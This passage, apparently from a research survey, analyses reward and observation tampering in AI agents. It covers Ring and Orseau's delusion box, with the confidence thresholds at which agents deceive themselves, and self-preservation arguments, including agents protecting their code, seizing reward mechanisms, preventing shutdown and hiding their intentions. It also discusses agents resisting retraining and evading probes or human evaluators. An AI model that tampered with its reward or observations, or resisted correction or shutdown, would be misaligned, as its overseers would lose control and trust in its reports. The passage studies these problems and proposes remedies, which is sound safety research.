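The agent cannot learn the likelihood from experience within this model, because it never observes the intended reward function or the intended reward. Designers can derive a likelihood by assuming that the user pursues the task more or less rationally. That assumption fails for data the agent has corrupted, because those data need not resemble a rational user's behaviour.

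### The counterfactual reward function

The other design does not require specifying a likelihood. A *counterfactual* agent maximises the reward function that would now be running if a fixed, safe policy had chosen the actions instead. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a reward function written down and placed in an envelope. If the agent has to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own and put that inside. If it has to maximise the function that people *would have* put there if they had never switched it on, it learns nothing about that function by writing its own.

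*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the method to a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Random checks cover 1% of customers, and the robot loses a point for each wrong decision they find. A customer's appearance matches their true age group two times in three. For a customer who looks too young, giving a wristband and then a drink earns about 0.99 points on average, while withholding both earns 0. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband.

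Armstrong and O'Rourke make the drinks reward depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. Giving out a wristband no longer affects this condition, and the robot now serves only customers it believes are old enough. The robot loses a point for each check, so checking every card would be a poor policy to follow, but it is a good basis for the reward.

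In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to the intended reward function. Under the same three assumptions, the agent's only instrumental goal for the running reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

The prediction is reliable only if users respond the same way in the actual world and the imagined one. A counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, such as one that responds to a problem the agent caused. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider the method unsuitable if people need actual control over the agent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude more generally that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly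 be riggable.

Both forms of uninfluenceable learning can require a lot of computation, and both give the agent an incentive to gather information. This incentive is often useful, but it could also lead an agent to force its user to reveal what they want. The definition of uninfluenceable learning allows this, because an honest answer obtained by force is still evidence about a fact that the agent did not change.

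In return, these agents prepare for corrections they have not yet received. For example, an agent unsure whether rocks or diamonds matter may avoid moves that would ruin its chances with either. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest combining this foresight with the TI-ignoring agent's indifference by having the agent ignore the possibility that someone will change its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace that process with one that always returns the running reward function. The agent has no incentive to prevent the replacement, and afterwards it acts as an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

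## Which agents would feed themselves false observations?

An agent whose reward function never changes can still collect unearned reward by falsifying the observations the function receives. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the extreme case, in which the agent can replace its observations with anything it likes. They compared four agents that differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look, and argued that three would deceive themselves.

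### The delusion box

The four agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. The agent treats its environment as an unknown computer program. It starts by giving every possible program *q* a probability ρ(*q*), and discards a program once its output no longer matches the agent's observations. After a history *h* of actions and observations, ρ(*h*) is the total initial probability of the programs that still fit. No computer could run AIXI, but its unlimited computing power rules out lack of skill as an explanation, so if such an agent chooses to deceive itself, the cause must be its objective.

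At time *t*, the agent values histories and actions by two linked formulas:

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha) \qquad\qquad v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

The utility function *u* scores a history, and the horizon function *w* sets how much each future step counts. The value of a history is its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by the probability of each possible observation *o*. The agent takes the action with the highest value. These formulas contain actions and observations but not the state of the world, so the agent has no reason to prefer a delivered parcel to an illusion that produces the same observations.

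Ring and Orseau split the environment into an *inner environment*, which stands for the ordinary world, and a *delusion box* between that world and the agent. One part of each action, *a*<sup>e</sup>, acts on the inner environment. The other part is a program, *d*, that the box applies to whatever the inner environment sends back.

```
          a^e                          o^e                    o
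Agent ------------> Inner environment -----> Delusion box ------------> Agent
  |                                               ^
  +------------------ program d ------------------+
```

The agent therefore receives *o* = *d*(*o*<sup>e</sup>). At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged. The inner environment cannot read the program, and the agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident that a box exists as the argument requires.

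| Agent | Utility of a history | Which steps count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next *m* steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, with the weight halving at each step | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, equally | Yes |
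| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), which is higher for a less probable history | Only the step *m* steps ahead | Not consistently |

### How confident must the agent be?

The reward-seeking agent, which Ring and Orseau call the reinforcement-learning agent, can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box but it does not use it. Trying the box brings an average reward of at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone brings at most r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent prefers the box once

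$$P > P\bar r + (1-P) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is 67% sure the box exists. With an average of 0.9, it must be 91% sure. An agent that is good at its task needs more confidence, but the threshold is below 1 whenever the average reward is below 1. As Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions*, exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary.

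The formula gives the latest point at which the agent will switch, because it assumes the worst about trying the box. If honest work would earn r̄ whether or not the box exists, trying the box is better as soon as P exceeds r̄. For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is then 50% rather than 67%.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence. Suppose a delivery robot's goal counts as reached after three particular observations: the right door, a parcel on the step and a signature. Honest delivery takes ten steps. Because the weight halves at each step, honest delivery is worth at most 2<sup>−10</sup>, or 1/1024. Faking the three observations is worth 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 1/8, if the box exists. Faking is better once P/8 exceeds 1/1024, which happens at P = 1/128, or less than 1%. In general, if the shortest satisfying sequence of observations has length *k* and honest work takes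 *l* steps, the threshold is

$$P > 2^{\,k-l}$$

If honest delivery took four steps, the robot would have to be more than 50% sure. If it took three, the box would save no time, so the robot would gain nothing by using it. The threshold is so low in the ten-step case because the robot is extremely impatient.

The prediction-seeking agent's goal is to predict its next observation correctly. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent makes about −log<sub>2</sub> ρ(*q*) errors before it settles on the true program *q*. Suppose that program starts with a probability of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, while all the programs that contain a delusion box have a combined probability of 2<sup>−20</sup>. The agent then needs about 1,000 errors to learn exactly how its environment works, but only about 20 to become convinced that it has a box. It can then program the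 box to output only zeros and never make another error.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent stays out

The knowledge-seeking agent favours histories that were improbable in advance, because they rule out many possible environments. While it uses the box, however, its observations come from a program it wrote itself. Every environment with a box would return the same output, so the agent cannot rule any of them out. With the numbers above, ρ(*h*) would never fall below 2<sup>−20</sup>, whereas observations of the inner environment could bring it down towards 2<sup>−1000</sup>.

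Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, so it could still use it occasionally. The result covers only the agent's own observations, not an evaluator's.

The argument would fail if the box could generate random observations. Any particular random sequence is very improbable, so the box could satisfy this agent by producing one, without telling it anything about the world. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, shows the same weakness without a box. In a 10-by-10 grid, a tile next to the starting point emitted random signals. Agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise. An agent that valued changes in its beliefs about the environment ignored the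 noise and explored normally.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls these two designs entropy-seeking and information-seeking. Ring and Orseau's agent is entropy-seeking. Both designs eventually act optimally by their own standards if the environment is deterministic, but noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent. An information-seeking agent should be safer, because it would learn nothing from a delusion box that produces random observations.

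Neither is much use for a practical task such as delivering parcels. Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeking agent is too specialised to solve the problem for designers who want agents to do other things. In one *AIXIjs* test, an information-seeking agent was uncertain only about the location of a reward dispenser. Once it had found the dispenser, no action had any value for it, so it wandered at random. Hibbard's alternative is to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations.

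### How firm are these results?

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. Hibbard says the arguments about the three self-deceiving agents are formally written but incomplete, and notes that they do not depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a short proof that the optimal policy for a simpler reward-seeking agent is to tamper in every state. The proof assumes that one action, available in every state, always produces the maximum observed reward of 1, and that task-focused actions bring an expected reward of at most *r*<sub>task</sub>, which is less than 1. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, constant tampering yields a total reward of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible.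 A single task-focused step reduces the agent's expected reward by at least 1 − *r*<sub>task</sub>.

This lemma assumes the agent knows that the tampering action works, so it needs no probability threshold. It also assumes the action is available everywhere, so the agent doesn't have to travel or prepare. An agent that heavily discounts later rewards might do better by working if it would take a month to reach the camera.

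### Where reward and observation overlap

In Ring and Orseau's model, the reward-seeking agent's observation is the pair *o* = ⟨*õ*, *r*⟩, where *r* is the reward and *õ* is everything else. The agent can program the box to replace *r* with 1 and leave *õ* alone. This is reward function tampering, because it changes the output of whatever computed the reward. It is also observation tampering, because in this model the reward is part of the observation.

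The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have no separate reward to overwrite. They compute utility from their observations by a fixed rule, so they can tamper only by replacing those observations, and then they can no longer see what is really happening. The delivery robot that feeds itself a false image of a signature cannot see a truck coming towards it, while a reward-seeking robot can set its reward to the maximum and still see the truck and avoid it.

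Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, but one that can still reason and receive information from the world, which could make it more dangerous to people who want to stop it. If a designer removed the separate reward and had the agent compute it from the camera image, the agent would lose information by tampering, but it would still have an incentive to tamper wherever the extra reward outweighed that loss. Fixing the agent's objective does not solve the problem either. Ring and Orseau note that even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could use the box.

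### Why a reward-seeking agent may act only to survive

So far, the agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing can damage them. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An external, infinitely fast computer runs whatever code is there. They also define a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its code matches the original and 0 otherwise.

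They argue that the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent under these conditions:

- The code can be only the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0.
- The information part of the observation can hold everything that the inner environment sends, including the true reward. The agent can therefore fake its reward without losing any information.
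- The agent already knows its environment and acts optimally in it.
- Both agents look equally far ahead.

While the original code runs, the agent sets the box to show a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces that code, the reward is 0. So the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is also when the survival agent receives its utility. Since both agents have the same utility at every step, they have the same best plan.

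Suppose an agent that already receives full reward at every step faces a 1% chance per step that something will permanently replace its code. If its horizon is very long, it can expect about 100 such steps. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises that to about 1,000. Since the agent can't increase its reward per step, it puts its remaining effort into lasting longer.

The restriction to two versions of the code matters. If a third version also set the reward to 1, the reward-seeking agent would lose no reward if that version replaced it, but the survival agent would lose its utility. Ring and Orseau suggest that the result has broader implications for real agents, and that a learning agent should behave similarly in the long run, but they argue it only for the special case.

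The other agents face harder choices. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the delusion box. Or it might pursue its goal without the box, if that is less dangerous. A prediction-seeking agent has to observe the world to avoid danger, but then it makes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it needs its intelligence to keep learning, but survival alone does not achieve its goal.

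Survival can also conflict with learning. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, the environment deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually stops taking that action permanently, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a future AI system trying to maximise its long-term reward would do best to seize control of the reward mechanism and then make sure that nobody switched it off. They compare such a system to a bear that learns tricks for fish as a cub and takes the fish once it is grown. The system would need electricity and spare parts, and it might hide its intentions until it had enough power to succeed.

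This version drops Ring and Orseau's restriction to two programs, but it also lacks their exact equivalence. The agent preserves itself to protect its flow of reward, so how much self-preservation is worthwhile depends on the threats, the agent's abilities and how far ahead it plans. Bengio and colleagues also have to explain why a trained system would pursue reward at all, whereas Ring and Orseau build this into the agent's utility function. Bengio and colleagues cite *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) for the claim that tampering is optimal under "mild assumptions". Cohen also co-wrote the paper by Bengio and colleagues, so it is not independent support for that claim.

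### Can an agent learn what its reward stands for?

Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute an agent's conclusion that people wanted the reward to be sent. If they are right, a designer can't rely on a capable agent to treat reward as a message about what people want and pursue what they want instead of the message.

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a *distal* model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, or a *proximal* model, in which the reward equals the number the camera sees. Both models fit the data perfectly as long as nothing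 comes between the box and the camera.

The agent can test them by holding up a piece of paper with a different number on it:

| Situation | Box displays | Camera sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in between | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper with a "1" on it | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The test refutes the distal model, but no test can refute the proximal model in the same way, because the agent's reward data always arrive through the camera. An agent that maximises reward will then try to control what the camera sees, even though the box is perfect and the designers made no mistake about what is good.

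The obvious fix is to tell the agent that the reward from the paper test didn't count, for example by pressing a button that marks it as false. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen replies that the proximal model needs only a small amendment: the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He leaves open whether many such complications could make the proximal model so elaborate that the agent would never consider it.

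The argument that an agent will adopt the proximal model uses four assumptions. Cohen gives a case in which each could fail:

| Assumption about the agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | A system with a narrow task may do well without any such hypothesis |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Designers can deliberately build an agent that doesn't; Cohen has designed one |
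| It does not begin with a strong bias towards the distal model | For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates the game |
| It can test the two models cheaply | For an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, a test uses up too much of the time that matters |

The argument that tampering would lead to catastrophe needs two further assumptions. The first is that the agent has enough possible actions that it could probably take control of its reward by force. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat people in a contest that it can win. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would then use all available energy to protect its camera, because there is always some remaining risk to reduce, and would leave no energy for people. If either assumption failed, the agent could still prefer a false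 observation to a good world, but Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would act on this preference, because people would notice and switch it off.

The interviewers ask why the agent wouldn't just edit the memory cell that stores its reward, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that the edit alone would be a poor plan. Someone might shut the agent down the next day, so it would still need to protect its computer, as in Ring and Orseau's survival result.

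Other researchers have published the objection that training uses reward to select behaviour, but this doesn't mean that the resulting system wants reward. Similarly, if breeders always breed from the dog that performs best, later dogs may perform well without knowing that anyone was selecting them. Cohen replies that a system facing a long series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what success means in each one. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that a system could become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to.

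This reply works for an agent that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. It is weaker for a system that has learned to value winning and reads the score only to find out how to win. Such a system might correctly predict that editing the score would raise its reward and still not want to edit it. An agent can learn from the paper test what its reward will be, but whether it cares about that reward depends on how training has shaped its goals. Bengio and colleagues expect a sufficiently intelligent system to reinterpret its past successes as changes to a memory cell, even if it never had a chance to tamper during training. The objectors expect it to keep pursuing the goals it had when it discovered the cell.

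## Do the remedies for reward function tampering also stop observation tampering?

Current-reward-function optimisation and uninfluenceable learning both control which reward function scores an agent's plans. Observation tampering leaves that function unchanged but gives it false input, so neither remedy stops the tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid to demonstrate the problem, then analyse two other remedies that change the reward function's input.

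### Pictures taped over the camera

In the new grid, the reward function never changes. At each step, it counts the diamonds in the latest image of the goal area. The agent sees the same image, which covers only the four tiles above and to the right of it.

```
  .            .          .          goal     goal
  .            .          Diamond    goal     goal
  .            Agent      .          .        Rock
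  + diamond    + rock     .          .        .
```

Each visit to the "+ diamond" tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four positions in the image, and each visit to the "+ rock" tile adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

The agent can complete the intended task in two moves, stepping up and then right to push the diamond into the goal area. One real diamond there gives a reward of 1 per step. An agent that fills its view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area can observe a reward of 4 per step, while the real diamond stays where it was. If the preparation takes 15 moves, tampering brings more reward in any episode of at least 20 steps.

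Write C<sub>t</sub> for the condition of the camera, meaning the relation between the features that matter to the task and the image. The observation and the reward are then:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\,C_t) \qquad\qquad R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t;\,\Theta_t)$$

The reward function may use the whole record of observations and actions, although the one in the grid uses only the latest image. The agent's actions can change C<sub>t</sub>, just as they could change the reward function Θ<sub>t</sub> in the earlier model. The two graphs differ only in where the lower path joins the upper one:

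```
Modifiable reward function

  A1 ----> S2 -------------> R2
  |                          ^
  +------> Θ2 ---------------+

Modifiable observations

  A1 ----> S2 ----> O2 ----> R2
  |                 ^
  +------> C2 ------+
```

In both graphs, a directed path leads from the action through the corruptible part to the reward, so a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper.

### Why scoring by the present function does not help

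Current-reward-function optimisation replaces the later functions Θ<sub>t</sub> in the agent's objective with the current one, Θ<sub>k</sub>. In the new grid these are the same function, so the replacement changes nothing. The agent predicts that taping on the pictures will lead to images with four diamonds. Its current function scores those images 4, so the agent goes to fetch the pictures. TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents both do this, because they differ only in how they treat later changes to their objective, and the objective doesn't change here.

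Learning the reward function correctly does not help either if the function scores images. Suppose a direct-learning agent has worked out from the user's behaviour that the user wants diamonds in the goal area, but its designers let it represent this goal only as a rule for scoring images. The agent would still tape pictures over the lens, even though it was certain of its goal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore conclude that the designers of such an agent have to redefine the task as a function of the agent's beliefs.

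### Rewards that depend on the whole history

A simpler remedy is a *history-based* reward function, which receives the agent's actions as well as the latest image. A real diamond and a picture of one look the same in the latest image, but the actions show that the agent visited the picture tile on the way.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy π, which may depend on the whole history, reliably performs the task. The proof consists of writing the function down:

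$$R(O_1,A_1,\ldots,O_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A_i=\pi(O_1,A_1,\ldots,O_i)\ \text{for every } i<t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent receives the full reward only if it follows π, a policy that performs the task. In the grid, this function rewards the agent for stepping up, stepping right and then staying put. π must be deterministic because a single record cannot show whether an agent followed a policy that chooses at random.

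The construction is useless in practice, because a designer who already has π can run it. People use reinforcement learning when they can recognise success but don't know how to achieve it. A more useful function would count the diamonds unless the history showed tampering, but its designer would have to anticipate every way to tamper. Even the existence claim can fail, because in a random or unfamiliar world a policy can perform the task reliably only if its observations carry some information about the task.

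History-based rewards do not, in general, stop reward function tampering. In the first grid, a history-based function could give zero reward for the rest of the episode once the agent has visited a parameter tile. But if the visit replaces that function, the new one computes all later rewards, so the penalty disappears and no longer deters the agent. Even if the original function could subtract 10 points before the change took effect, a standard agent that then observed 3 points per step instead of 1 would make up the loss in five steps.

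*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* reaches the same conclusion for an agent that can lock all its future rewards at a high value. The proof compares only the rewards that follow this action, so it holds whether the agent plans from a summary of its beliefs or from its full history. The remedy is to combine the two ideas. An agent that scores its plans by its current history-based function applies the penalty to every future in which it replaces that function.

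### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight but who he believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. This belief satisfies his wish for their happiness, and a film of happy dogs would add nothing, because he would know it was a film.

*Model-based Utility Functions* turns this into two steps. The agent first finds the program *q* that best explains its history *h*, taking into account the program's initial probability ρ(*q*). It then considers each sequence of hidden states *z* that the program might have passed through, and averages their utilities according to their probabilities:

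$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q) \qquad\qquad u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

The history has to include the agent's actions, because an agent that forgot it had taped a picture to the lens would have no reason to doubt the image.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden variable takes a new random value, true or false, every four steps. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value, and it can replace its observation with any value. If it leaves the observation alone, it knows the answer three times in four and guesses the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it permanently replaces the observation, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. An agent whose utility depended on the observation would replace it, because it could then show itself whatever value it had guessed and score 1 every time.

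The agent has to learn its model before it can apply this utility function, so Hibbard gives it a different utility function during training. In that period, the agent may replace the observation for a step or two and then find that the old value returns. Something outside the agent must have stored that value, so the model needs a variable for it that is separate from the observation. The designer's description, "the environment variable that is observed", then refers to the stored variable.

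Hibbard supports this with examples but does not prove it for any broad class of agents. The preference for accurate observations also depends on the world being partly unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model would learn nothing from further observations, so it would have no reason to keep its camera clear. Hibbard argues that our universe is random enough for observations to remain useful.

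### The predictive model becomes a target

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues generalise the proposal. A planning agent has a *predictive model*, which forecasts future observations, and a *belief state* B<sub>t</sub>, which summarises the past information the model uses. The belief state might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. A *belief-based* reward function takes B<sub>t</sub> as its input instead of the image.

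This protects the reward from a false image, but now the agent might tamper with the predictive model. In the earlier invented example, the agent can work, with a 0.7 chance of success, or spend its one turn tampering and certainly fail. In this version, it can also alter its predictive model to output success whatever happens, and its reward is the probability it assigns to success.

| Input to the reward function | Work | Cover the camera | Alter the predictive model |
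|---|---|---|---|
| The latest image | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| The belief produced by whichever model is then running | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| The belief produced by the present model | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that knows it covered the camera ignores the picture and assigns no probability to success, so it has no incentive to cover the camera. But it still gains by altering the model that forms its beliefs if its later beliefs come from the altered model. As with reward functions, the solution is for the agent to score future states with the beliefs that its *present* model would form.

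The agent then has a different reason to care about its model. Suppose the present model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model lists the two states in reverse order, so that the same confidence becomes (0.1, 0.9). The agent's reward function would misread the new beliefs and pay for the opposite outcome, although nothing in the world had changed. Write W<sub>t</sub> for the predictive model at time *t*. A TI-considering agent foresees that a new model would change its later actions, which creates this path:

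A<sub>1</sub> → W<sub>2</sub> → A<sub>2</sub> → S<sub>3</sub> → B<sub>3</sub> → R<sub>3</sub>

Such an agent may have an instrumental goal of preserving its predictive model, and could resist people who want to retrain it. It could also achieve the same end by making sure any new model comes with a matching reward function.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current predictive model will guide all its later actions. It must also be designed to assume that it will never learn about the world by inspecting later models. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model if the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

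However, an agent that does not resist a new model also does not check whether its reward function still fits the new model. If engineers install the reversed model and forget to update the reward function, the agent will start pursuing the wrong state at its next step.

The more general difficulty is often called an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) explains that an agent that replaces its way of describing the world has to translate its utility function into the new terms. An agent whose utility depends only on its inputs avoids this problem because the inputs keep their form, but it gains by falsifying them.

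### Combining the remedies

At time *k*, the combined agent uses its present predictive model to forecast the belief states that each policy would lead to. It scores those beliefs with its present reward function and chooses the policy π with the highest expected total:

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t>k} R\big(B^k_t;\,\Theta_k\big)\;\Big|\;B^k_k,\,W_k,\,\pi\Big]$$

The superscript *k* marks beliefs formed with the model W<sub>k</sub>. The agent takes the first action of the best policy and then plans again with whatever reward function and model it has at the next step. It ignores future changes to both, so it is TI-ignoring in two respects.

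| Remedy | Reward function tampering | Observation tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Removes the incentive to make reward easier to earn | No effect |
| Uninfluenceable learning | Removes the incentive to change what the agent is expected to learn | No effect if the learned function scores observations |
| History-based reward alone | Fails once the agent replaces the function | Works in principle |
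| Belief-based reward alone | Fails once the agent replaces the function | Works if the beliefs are accurate and the function can interpret them |
| Belief-based reward with TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimisation | Removes the incentive | Works under the same condition |

The combination relies on the same assumptions as its parts. The reward function and the predictive model must both be private, and the score of a future belief must not depend on which reward function is running by then. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also assume separate time steps, clearly defined channels for actions and observations, and a fixed task.

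In the causal graph for the combination, no path leads from a later reward function or predictive model to the agent's score, so the path theorem rules out an incentive to influence either. It does not rule out an incentive to influence the camera, because a path still runs from the action through the camera, the observation and the belief to the reward. The agent leaves the camera alone because an accurate belief accounts for the tampering, and that accuracy depends on the predictive model. An agent that did not understand that its photograph blocked the lens could still be rewarded for putting it there.

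### What the beliefs must contain

The reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent could earn reward by reaching beliefs that the function misinterprets. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepts that his proposal needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious failures. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This argument is fair for ordinary mistakes, but less reassuring for an agent whose model is accurate but hard to interpret, because such an agent could be very capable while its reward function misinterpreted its beliefs.

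The belief state must also contain the relevant facts. It summarises the history, so it cannot contain more information than the history does. Training a model to predict observations also does not reward it for tracking a fact that will never affect one. In the grid, the real diamond's position can affect later images because the agent can remove the pictures. If the pictures were permanent and filled the view, every later image would show four diamonds, and the model could predict perfectly without representing the real one.

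Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest giving the reward only once it is clear that the agent has completed the task, so that the agent has a reason to produce observations that show whether it succeeded. Whether this works depends on the exact rule. Suppose the invented agent has done its work and thinks there is a 0.7 probability that it succeeded. It can now look at the result or cover the camera.

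| Reward rule | Look | Cover the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the probability of success | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pay 1 if that probability is at least 0.95 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Pay 1 if that probability is at least 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

Under the last rule, the agent covers the camera because it gains by remaining ignorant, even though its beliefs are accurate and the reward function interprets them correctly. Hibbard's formula avoids this because it takes a probability-weighted average of utilities, as the first rule does. Designers therefore have to check whether the reward function rewards uncertainty, as well as whether it interprets beliefs correctly.

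### Later work on beliefs and rewards

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues left open whether belief-based rewards would be easy to train and whether designers could encourage transparent beliefs. Few researchers have built such rewards. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world, and notes that few reward functions in textbooks depend on anything else, though curiosity rewards are one exception.

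*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested whether agents learn the facts on which their reward depends. The agents had to steer a simple machine towards a target state. They saw every symbol it produced but never its state. An agent could earn reward through a shortcut without representing the state. Training an agent to predict observations recovered the state only as those observations became more informative. The problem was also easier than the one in the grid, because the full history always determined the state.

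Interpreting a learned model is a further difficulty. The Alignment Forum post *we need a field of reward function design* lists the problem of finding which variables in a model learned from scratch correspond to a person or to human values, if any do. One response is *Agent-BRACE* (2026), which trains one model to state its beliefs in words, with a level of uncertainty for each, and another to choose actions. The first model earns reward when its statements match the true state of the environment and when they follow logically from new observations, and also when the agent completes its task. The trainers need to know the true state to check the statements. The action model's reward still comes from the environment, so the method does not test whether a belief-based reward would prevent tampering.

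*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* addresses the problem of a changing representation in networks that learn to judge how harmful an action would be to another person. When further training changes a network's internal representation, the method searches for a new way to read the required judgements from it, and rejects the update if none works with a set margin. In one experiment, networks protected this way caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The method in effect updates the reward function to match each new predictive model, but the simulated world was small enough to list every judgement that had to be preserved.

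Moving the reward function's input inside the agent gives no protection if the agent can write to that input directly. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents a reward for relieving internal needs and an action that reset those needs. With that action available, the agents rarely learned to solve their task. The experiment shows why the source of the internal signal matters, but it does not count against Hibbard's proposal, because the needs were not beliefs that a model inferred from evidence.

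In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) describe the closest practical parallel to a belief-based reward. To train a language model to correct or retract its false claims, they first trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activity whether a correction or retraction had dealt with the false claim. A stronger model with web search supplied the labels. They then trained a copy of the language model with the probes' estimates as the main part of its reward. The full system, which also monitored the answers and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Training alone accounted for 10 percentage points of that reduction.

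During training, the probes that supplied the reward took their readings from a frozen copy of the original model. Like scoring by the present predictive model, this prevents the student from earning reward by changing its own internal activity. But the student still writes the text that the frozen model processes, so it could learn wording that misleads the probes. Prasad and colleagues found that, in their experiment, learning to make good corrections was easier than evading the probes, but they think this could plausibly change with further optimisation.

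## What does training reward when the human evaluator sees only part of what happened?

The reward often comes from people's judgements rather than from a program or the agent's own beliefs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of recorded attempts at a task and choose the better one. An algorithm fits a reward function that explains their choices, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise that function. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies what goes wrong if the algorithm has to estimate the state of the world. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which the algorithm sees everything but the human does not. For example, an agent may run hundreds of commands in the background while its user sees only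 a short log.

### The observation return

Write *s* for a history, meaning the whole sequence of states from start to finish, and G(*s*) for its true return, the total reward by the human's own standard. Theories of RLHF usually assume that the human prefers the history with the higher return, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger:

$$P(s \text{ preferred to } s') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G(s)-G(s')]\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

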